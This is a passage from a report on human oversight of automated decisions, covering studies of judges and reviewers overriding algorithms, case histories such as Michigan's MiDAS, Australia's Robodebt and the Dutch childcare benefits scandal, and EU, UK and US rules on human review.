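
| | Must post cash bail | Needless cash bail | Released and arrested again | Total errors |
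|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 200 | 120 | 170 | 290 |
| Tool, following its own recommendations | 400 | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| Tool, limited to the judge's number | 200 | 110 | 160 | 270 |

The tool ranks defendants better than the judge does, but its threshold is too strict. The judge looks better if we compare the first two rows, as in Dane County, while the tool looks better if we compare the first and last rows, as in the mid-Atlantic city. Both findings would be correct. In Dane County the tool's extra mistakes were mostly needless cash bail, which a strict threshold would produce, but a poor ranking could too.

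The methods have different weaknesses. The Dane County trial needs few assumptions, but it is small and gives only a range for how well the tool performs alone. The mid-Atlantic study has 20 times as many cases, but its algorithm never decided any of them, and the comparison depends on the fitted lines. The judges may also have differed. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, a study of one county could easily include such a judge.

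The example in the table suggests that an agency look at the threshold before blaming the machine or the reviewers. If officials keep overriding refusals and an audit shows that the overrides are usually right, moving the threshold might correct most of those refusals without human review.

### Recommendations that shift the blame

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of recommending a decision to judges from that of giving them a risk score. Court officers there already scored defendants from 0 to 24 on a checklist and told the judge by phone whether the risk of misconduct was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the law also recommended that judges not require money bail from anyone with a low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation with a few words,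 such as "flight risk".

The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant. Yet among low- and moderate-risk cases, the share of defendants who did not have to post money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. This suggests that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk.

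Part of that increase may have come from the new law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which some had apparently ignored until then. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases, and corrects for the rest. She also focuses on defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Those just above it have nearly the same scores as those just below, but more of them have earlier felony convictions (about 60%, compared with 40%). Albright therefore subtracts the difference in leniency that existed between the two groups before the law changed. For defendants just below the line, the recommendation alone made a lenient decision 30–40% more likely.

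Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved. Judges therefore have a reason to be too harsh. A recommendation to release protects them from blame, because they can say they followed the state legislature's advice. Albright points to New York judges who said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

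The results fit this explanation, but she didn't measure blame or judges' fear of it. Judges may also have wanted to follow what the legislature thought was right, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Her results show how often judges required money, but not whether they required it from the right people.

If Albright is right, the same motive could make an official reluctant to override a machine's recommendation to refuse a claim. If she pays the father in Glasgow against the machine's recommendation and he turns out to be ineligible, she has to explain why she ignored it. If she follows the recommendation and he was eligible, part of the blame falls on the computer, and the mistake may never come to light. Grant-only automation largely avoids this, because the machine never recommends a refusal. An agency could also state in writing that officials won't be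 penalised for a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong.

### People who were not swayed

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers built two models that predicted admission about equally well. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw, so they could test the effect of a higher score without deliberately showing anyone a worse model's output.

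When the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Larger disagreements between the models didn't produce consistently larger effects.

This is only partly reassuring for an applicant who happened to get the less generous model. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. The data are compatible with an effect of up to about one percentage point, which would raise such an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

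The result also doesn't show that the officers were good at correcting the models. They may have paid the scores little attention, or they may have used them but sensibly ignored small differences. Lee and colleagues couldn't measure how often the officers caught the models' mistakes, because there is no correct answer to who deserves a place. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications to read first, with no recommendation and no cut-off. In Kentucky, judges got an explicit recommendation, and it changed many of their decisions. The contrast is consistent with Albright's view that scores and recommendations affect people differently, though the institutions differ in many other ways.

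Child-welfare hotlines provide a better test of whether staff notice mistakes. Call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and some of them see a risk score for each family. In a 2020 study described by Lee and colleagues, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the family's risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This goes against the general pattern in Green's review, where public servants, like laypeople, tended to override algorithms in ways that made decisions worse.

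The finding means that the screeners' catch rate was higher than their false override rate. This shows some ability to tell good scores from bad ones, but it doesn't guarantee that their overrides reduced the number of errors. If screeners overrode 40% of wrong scores and 20% of correct ones, for example, the break-even condition implies that their overrides would reduce errors only if more than a third of the scores were wrong. Requiring a supervisor's approval may help if it discourages weak overrides more than strong ones.

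Staff can also have knowledge that a machine lacks. At Georgia State University, where an algorithm flags students who may need help, Schechtman and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on such knowledge.

The effect of discretion on racial gaps has varied. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and colleagues of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and the screeners' judgment reduced it to 9%. But in an earlier paper on Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. An agency needs to check its own decisions to know whether human review makes a system more or less fair.

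### Limiting the number of overrides

An agency that bans overrides because most reviewers make too many would also lose the good ones. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested a compromise at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 vending machines. An AI system decides how much of each product to stock in each machine. They randomly divided 553 workers into three groups. One group couldn't change the system's decisions, another could change them freely, and the last could only reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine.

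| Overrides allowed | Stock, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm found |

With the limit, the company got about two-thirds of the reduction in stock without losing sales. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to workers saving their two allowed changes for the products where changes mattered most. Experienced workers gained the most from the limit, which makes sense if they had more private information.

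Whether free overrides were bad for the company depends on what unsold stock costs it. If the products spoil quickly, carrying 1.95% less stock might be worth losing 1.19% of sales. But the limit still seems to be the better policy unless the additional saving in stock is worth more than the lost sales.

A limit on overrides is harder to defend when each decision affects a different person, who has a right to a correct one, than when the decisions are about vending machines. If an official finds five wrongful refusals in a day and may correct only two, three families go without money so that she will think harder about the other two.

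However, the company limited overrides in only one direction. A benefits agency could likewise limit how often officials turn the machine's grants into refusals, while letting them reverse any number of refusals. An official who reached the limit could pass further cases to a colleague, with evidence, so that clear fraud wouldn't get through. This would suit an agency that considers wrongful refusals the worse error. Nobody seems to have tested it, and officials with a backlog may respond to incentives differently from people who restock vending machines.

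### What an override rate can and cannot show

In the mid-Atlantic city, the override rate was poor evidence that review worked, though agencies may be tempted to use it that way because overrides are easy to count. Judges there overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations, and most of the judges made the results worse by doing so. The rate also couldn't have identified the better judges, who overrode the tool about as often as the others.

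In other work, a high override rate may be a warning sign. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who often overrode a hiring recommendation ended up with worse employees. But an agency that responded by discouraging all overrides would also lose the overrides its best reviewers make.

An override rate doesn't show how much a machine influences decisions. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in roughly three-quarters of the cases where the judge saw them and nearly 70% of the cases where the judge didn't, so the high match rate isn't evidence of deference. In Kentucky, the recommendation had a large effect even though judges still required money in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. To measure influence, an agency needs a comparison group of cases in which officials decide without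 seeing the machine's output. It could get one by hiding the output in a small random share of cases.

Changes in the override rate are also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of judges in Virginia, who used risk scores less over time. The judges may have learned where the tool fails, or they may have gone back to old habits. An override rate could fall because a manager has started to ask reviewers why they disagree so often.

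Measuring each reviewer's accuracy is better in principle, but it takes a lot of cases. In the mid-Atlantic study, the average judge decided about 610 cases over nearly three and a half years and released about 500 people. With 500 releases and a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone can move a judge's measured rate by about three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the 2.4 points by which the average judge did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimate what share of judges did worse than the algorithm, and warn that most of their figures for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on.

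Skill does seem to last, since judges who did worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do worse in the second half too. An agency could therefore gain by giving its best reviewers more freedom to override, if it could identify them. The reasons officials give for their overrides are easier to judge than the officials themselves, because many officials give the same reasons. If 40 officials each reverse ten refusals because of a school's letter, ten cases are too few to reveal much about any one official, but the 400 together show fairly precisely how often such a letter is a good reason to override.

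## Case reports of automated decisions that went wrong

Counting reversals made for the same reason can also expose a bad rule. Michigan's computer kept finding for almost two years that people had cheated on unemployment benefits. When people appealed, judges upheld only 8% of the findings, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016).

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

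The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency wrote the system's rules, which it called logic trees, and a contractor programmed them. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes in detail how the rules worked.

MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had said. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had ten days to answer online or 14 by post, and if she didn't, MiDAS recorded that she had lied. The form didn't warn her that not answering would count against her. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if she also said that she hadn't meant to mislead anyone. The program couldn't determine intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

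MiDAS then billed claimants for the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, was billed for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She had stopped claiming in 2013 and wasn't reading the agency's messages when the questionnaire arrived in 2014. If claimants neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Many learned of the accusation only after the deadline, and the agency didn't mention in its notices that it could accept a late appeal for a good reason.

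Some of the discrepancies were not real. The 2018 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the plaintiffs' account of an "income-spreading" formula that averaged a claimant's earnings over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. The formula assigns him $500 of income for every week, so his truthful report that he earned nothing for those weeks looks like a lie.

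Staff could take over nearly every step, but they had to apply the same logic trees. The consulting firm CSG had advised the agency to let the computer recommend decisions and have an examiner review them. Under its plan, an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also wanted to end a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, although that hesitation probably protected some honest people.

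It isn't always clear whether a person took part in a decision. In one case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the computer's log marked the decisions as automatic and showed steps occurring within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

### Where the 93% error rate comes from

MiDAS is best known for being wrong 93% of the time. That figure comes from the agency's own review, as FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported at the time. The agency re-examined 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and overturned 20,965 of them, according to the Associated Press (2017). Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) credits the figure to the Michigan Auditor General, whose audit looked at appeals, among other things, and found that 92%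 didn't end in a clear win for the agency. The similar numbers may explain the confusion.

The 93% figure covers fewer than half of the roughly 53,600 cases then in question. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
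|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer flagged the case, then an investigator handled it | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the agency reversed about 70% of these findings. The fraud allegations from this period involved 49,910 people, more than the 40,000 cited in most accounts, though some of them had committed fraud.

A reversal also doesn't mean the claimant owed nothing. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. The error in those cases was to call them fraudsters and multiply the debt. That is serious, but it is different from inventing a debt, and the 93% figure doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

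By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 findings in which staff had been involved, according to its earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It had based 72% of those findings on quarterly averages, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15%, staff reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% the relevant information had arrived after the original decision. Better reviewers might therefore have prevented between a fifth and a quarter of these errors by phoning claimants and waiting longer for information. To prevent most of the rest, the agency would have had to change its rule on quarterly averages.

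The error rate in the table is about half as high for the cases investigators handled, but the agency didn't refer cases to them at random, and those cases may have had stronger evidence of fraud. The 44% error rate is better evidence that a reviewer who has to follow a bad rule will repeat its errors.

### How Michigan's errors came to light, and what it repaid

Until late 2015 the agency re-examined fraud findings only when someone appealed, according to a letter from Congressman Sander Levin quoted in The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program*. Claimants' advocates, lawsuits, local reporters and Levin then pushed for a wider review. The agency also had a financial reason not to review the findings closely. Levin wrote that the state took in $57 million from penalties, wages and tax refunds in the year to March 2015, while its fraud account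 had held $3 million in 2012.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). That averages about $6,700 each. By then, some of the accused had lost homes or gone bankrupt. The State of Michigan (2022) said a 2019 court decision had reduced the number of people who could share in the settlement.

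Some claims against the state's officials failed. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for two agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money from them, and the court found no earlier case clearly establishing that this was inadequate. It did not decide whether the notices met constitutional requirements.

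### Robodebt

Australia made the averaging mistake on a larger scale. According to Information Age, from 2015 its Department of Human Services estimated people's fortnightly earnings by dividing their yearly income from tax records by 26. If the estimate was higher than the income a person had reported, the system raised a debt against them. The calculation is right only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, so anyone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have underreported their income.

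The debt stood unless the person could disprove it. The department pursued overpayments from as far back as 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, so some people would have needed very old payslips. Others couldn't answer the letters because of disability or distress. The department was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers that identified them often lapsed, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

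Tribunals could cancel individual debts, and many of their decisions rejected income averaging. But only the government could end the scheme, and it kept averaging incomes until November 2019. A court case that year established that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful. By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It had collected over A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023).

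In 2020 the government cancelled the debts and settled a class action for A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only about A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after a royal commission had exposed how much officials knew about the scheme's legal problems. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's 2023 report, which said the scheme had traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money".

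A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A human would have helped if she had been free to ask the employer for the real fortnightly figures, or to drop the case when she couldn't get them. An official who still had to divide by 26 would have raised the same debts, although more slowly.

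In a smaller Australian case, a correct rule went out of date when the law changed. A 2022 amendment gave officials a choice about whether to cancel jobseekers' income support, but the automated process kept cancelling it as though they had none. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the government had unlawfully cancelled the income support of more than 900 jobseekers. The software still worked as designed, so a test against its original specification would not have revealed the problem.

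### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case is the strongest evidence here that putting a person in charge is not enough, because officials took part throughout. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether parents had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications officials should examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials weren't told why a file had been flagged.

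The harshest part was a legal rule, unrelated to the software, that made parents repay the whole benefit if they couldn't document all of their childcare costs. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share could owe all €10,000. If officials decided that she had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, she usually couldn't get a payment plan.

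Appealing didn't help much, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The National Ombudsman had criticised the tax authority's treatment of one group of parents in 2017, and lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept investigating. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month. It promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and tens of thousands have since qualified.

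In this case the machine, the rule and the staff all failed. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A better model would have spread the checks more fairly, but it would also have sent other parents to officials who applied the same rule. Even without the model, a family with one missing receipt would still have owed a year's benefit.

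### UnitedHealth and who makes the decision

Official bodies have established much of what went wrong in these three cases, but the parties are still litigating what happened at UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died began a proposed class action in November 2023, alleging that the company used the program in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing care.

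UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. According to its policy documents, "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make them. The plaintiffs say the human review was nominal. They allege in their complaint that only about 0.2% of patients appeal denials, and that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. No court has ruled on whether these claims are true.

The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the program was meant to work, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how its internal AI board reviewed it (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also produce records of how it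 evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended how much care to cover. It doesn't have to disclose the program's source code or data.

Those staff records may be more informative than the code. If managers penalised staff for departing from the estimate, a doctor's signature on each denial would hardly matter. The company's account would be more convincing if doctors often departed from the estimate without consequences.

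The order also mentions a report by the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and the program. This doesn't establish that the program caused the increase or that the additional denials were wrong.

By August 2026 the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against the claim that its customers had overpaid for insurance, according to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). That is four years after it began.

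### The safeguards that were missing

| | Michigan | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | UnitedHealth (disputed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before the decision took effect | None when the computer decided alone | Tax records only | Officials, who didn't know why a file was flagged | Doctors, according to the company |
| Who had to prove the case | The claimant | The recipient | The parent | The patient, on appeal |
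| Reviewer the person could reach | A judge, within 30 days | A tribunal, one debt at a time | Courts that upheld the rule until 2019 | An appeal, allegedly used by 0.2% |
| Response to reversals | No wider review until late 2015 | Averaging continued | Few reversals to notice | Allegedly none |

In all three public schemes, the person had to disprove the agency's case. Gilman, in a law review article that begins with MiDAS, calls this a "fraud-first presumption". It makes the other gaps worse, because an agency that treats silence as guilt has no need to verify anything when a letter goes to an old address. When a questionnaire wasn't returned, Michigan could have sent the file to an official by default, with no finding against the claimant. This would have taken staff time, but people would not have lost wages because they didn't reply.

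Delaying the effect of a decision protects people whose payments would otherwise stop, but it did less for those who no longer received benefits. The four Michigan plaintiffs in the 2023 ruling had months or years before the state took their money. A delay helps only if somebody checks the case in that time or the person knows she has to act.

An agency can easily count reversals on appeal because it already has the results. But the people who appeal may have the strongest cases, as with re-determinations in Scotland. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 20, and 18 of those appeals succeed. The 90% reversal rate shows that at least 18 denials were wrong, but the 9,980 that nobody appealed could be nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

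A high reversal rate is therefore a reason to check a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. In Michigan, most of the people who did not appeal had also been wrongly accused. When the agency finally examined the unappealed findings that the computer had made alone, it reversed 85% of them, not far below the share it had failed to defend on appeal.

Agencies also need a point of comparison. Michigan's judges upheld only 8% of the agency's fraud findings, compared with 21% of its decisions in appeals that didn't involve fraud. Both rates were poor, but the rate for fraud was much worse. Counting reversals by the rule behind each decision would be even more useful. In Australia, a list of tribunal decisions that rejected averaging would have shown that averaging was the problem.

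This warning fails in the Dutch case because the courts applied the same harsh rule as the tax authority, so a low reversal rate would have seemed reassuring. An agency in that position has to look at the harm done by decisions that correctly apply the rule, for example by counting the families that lose a whole year's benefit over a small sum.

### Would officials have erred less?

These cases are a poor guide to how often automated systems fail, because journalists and inquiries investigate scandals, not systems that pay people the right amount. New Zealand's accident scheme has accepted claims automatically since 2018 without a comparable failure. To estimate how common serious failures are, researchers would need to list all the automated systems that agencies use and check each one's decisions.

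They are also weak evidence that officials would have made fewer mistakes. Michigan never tested its staff on the same cases under a better rule, and its review looked only for wrongful accusations, not for fraud the system had missed. Officials who hesitated to find fraud before 2013 may have missed more of it.

In Michigan, though, officials had probably accused fewer innocent people than the computer did, because they made far fewer accusations. Levin wrote that the system made about 27,000 fraud findings in the year to March 2015, five times the usual number. Even if all the earlier findings were wrong, then, officials had falsely accused at most about 5,400 people a year. The agency later reversed 70% of the findings across its whole review. If the same share of the 27,000 were wrong, the computer made about 19,000 false accusations that year. It could have been more accurate than the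 staff it replaced and still have falsely accused more than three times as many people.

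## What laws require of human review

Laws on automated decisions mostly require that a person take part in the decision or be available to review it afterwards. They differ in which decisions they cover, whether a review happens automatically or only on request, and what the reviewer must be able to do. Few would have required Michigan to find out whether its computer was more accurate than its staff, and hardly any limit how often the machine may be wrong.

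### The EU's right to a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions with legal effects, such as refusing a benefit, and decisions that affect someone about as seriously. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruitment with no human involvement.

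An organisation can still automate the whole decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene. If it relies on EU or national law, that law must provide suitable safeguards, which legislators have some freedom to choose.

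In practice, people usually get a review under Article 22 only if they ask for one. The article doesn't describe what the reviewer must know or be able to do. European regulators have tried to fill that gap with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green).

Article 22 also sets no maximum error rate. A recital, which is an explanatory passage without binding force of its own, advises organisations to minimise the risk of errors. But a lender that wrongly refuses 2% of good applicants has the same duties under the article as one that wrongly refuses 20%.

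Organisations could use the word "solely" to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A rejected loan applicant had asked SCHUFA, the German credit agency, to disclose the data behind a poor score. SCHUFA revealed little and argued that it only supplied scores, while its customers made the decisions. If that argument had succeeded, the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to do so.

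The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that binds organisations even if nobody invokes it.

The judgment leaves open how strongly a lender must draw on a score. A regulator can't settle this by counting how often the lender follows the score, because people often agree with a machine whose output they haven't seen, as the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial did. It would be more useful to know whether a bank employee ever overrides the score when she has a good reason to disagree with it.

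The remedy is also awkward. Someone at SCHUFA can recheck a score, but only the bank can grant the loan.

### A proposed change that is not yet law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU data law. The new wording would permit organisations to make such automated decisions, but only in the same three situations as before, rather than give people a right not to face them. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording.

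EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this change moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Although "forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" logically cover the same decisions, the wording could matter in doubtful cases because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

The other half of the change, whose effect is clearer, is that a fully automated decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Suppose a bank receives 500 loan applications a month and has enough staff to read them all. At present, a customer can argue that full automation isn't necessary because staff could decide the applications. Under the Commission's wording, that argument would fail. Under the accompanying recital, organisations should choose the least intrusive of several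 equally effective automated systems, but the comparison doesn't include human decision-makers.

The Commission left the paragraph on safeguards alone, so a customer whom the bank refused could still have asked for a person to intervene.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were unenthusiastic about the Commission's proposed change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the Council's February draft, which appeared to have dropped the change. Barczentewicz (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that a later draft, from May, kept the "right not to be subject" and moved the looser reading of "necessary" into a recital. He thinks the Commission's version was more useful and regrets the move. If the recital survives, a court could still use it to interpret the article's unchanged words, so the article's effect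 may change even though its binding text does not.

In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the GDPR simplifications in the presidency's latest draft. None of them concerned Article 22.

*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* summarises that position without mentioning automated decisions. The European Parliament must still work through more than 1,000 amendments and agree its own position before the two sides can negotiate. The existing Article 22 therefore remains law, and the Council seems unlikely to accept a large change to it.

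### Designing a machine that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess benefit claims, creditworthiness or job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

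These safeguards apply without anyone having to request them. But Article 14 only guarantees that a person can override a decision, and doesn't require anyone to examine it. It requires oversight to match the risks, but sets no maximum number of decisions per overseer. An agency could give one well-trained official the power to reverse any of 10,000 decisions a day, and a regulator would have to argue about whether this oversight was effective.

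Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person accepts 40% of false matches and rejects 5% of true ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, requiring both to confirm a match means that only 16% of false matches are accepted, but almost 10% of true ones are rejected. That trade seems right when a false match leads to an arrest.

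The real benefit may be smaller, because two officers looking at the same blurry picture will often make the same mistake. A study that Green cites found that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the second check for policing and border control, where it matters most, if legislators consider it disproportionate.

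The AI Act comes closer than the GDPR to regulating error rates. Developers must test high-risk systems against thresholds they set in advance, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and state that level in the instructions. An agency could compare the stated figure with its own officials' error rate before buying the system. The Act doesn't require this comparison, and its oversight provisions don't specify any test of how many errors overseers catch.

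These duties do not yet apply to benefits offices. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in June the Council adopted a law postponing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as benefits, credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

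### Couriers and drivers

The strictest EU rules on human review are in the Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through platforms, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, end the contract, or do something equally damaging, even if the worker hasn't asked for human review. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

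For other important decisions, the worker can demand an explanation and then a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation. These rules cover decisions that an automated system took or "supported", so a platform can't avoid them by having an employee click "approve".

The directive also requires that reviewers have the competence, training and authority to override the system, and it forbids the platform to dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for doing so. Advisers in Poland's job centres could at least have cited such a rule when managers told them not to override the algorithm.

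Requiring a person to decide every suspension is practical because suspensions are rare. Suppose a platform assigns two million deliveries a month and suspends 500 couriers. At 20 minutes per file, reviewing the suspensions takes about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Reviewing the assignments at that pace would take more than 4,000 people. The directive requires a person to decide suspensions, where a mistake costs a courier their income, but lets software assign deliveries.

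At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must change the system or stop using it. The directive therefore requires platforms to examine results as well as procedure, but not to check whether human managers would have done better.

### Britain's 2025 reform

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now make significant decisions by machine alone on most of the legal grounds in data protection law. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

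The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. That wording should cover the most obvious cases in which a person approves an automated decision without reviewing it. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so the test could become stricter or looser without a new Act of Parliament.

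The right to human intervention applies only when a computer decides alone. For Scottish Child Payment, that happens only when it makes an award, so the right oddly belongs to families whose claims succeeded. A case worker refused the Glasgow father's claim, so he has to rely on social security law, which entitles him to a re-determination.

Whether reviews happen automatically or only on request can matter more than how good the reviewers are. Suppose a British lender's machine refuses 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them wrongly, and one in five of both the rightly and the wrongly refused asks for a review. That is about the rate at which people challenge refusals of Scottish Child Payment. Even perfect reviewers would help only 200 of the 1,000 wrongly refused. If the lender reviewed every refusal, reviewers who caught only half of the mistakes would help 500. But the lender would have to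 do five times as many reviews, and if the reviewers also reversed 5% of the correct refusals, it would make 450 loans to people who shouldn't have had them.

Applicants with strong cases are probably more likely to ask for review, which narrows the gap between review on request and automatic review. Lenders would still have good reason to prefer review only on request, and the people they wrongly refuse would have good reason to want it to be automatic.

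### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so states have written their own rules. California's privacy regulator has issued regulations on automated decision-making technology, and businesses that already use it must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They apply to larger businesses but not to government agencies, so they wouldn't cover a California agency using a system like Michigan's fraud system.

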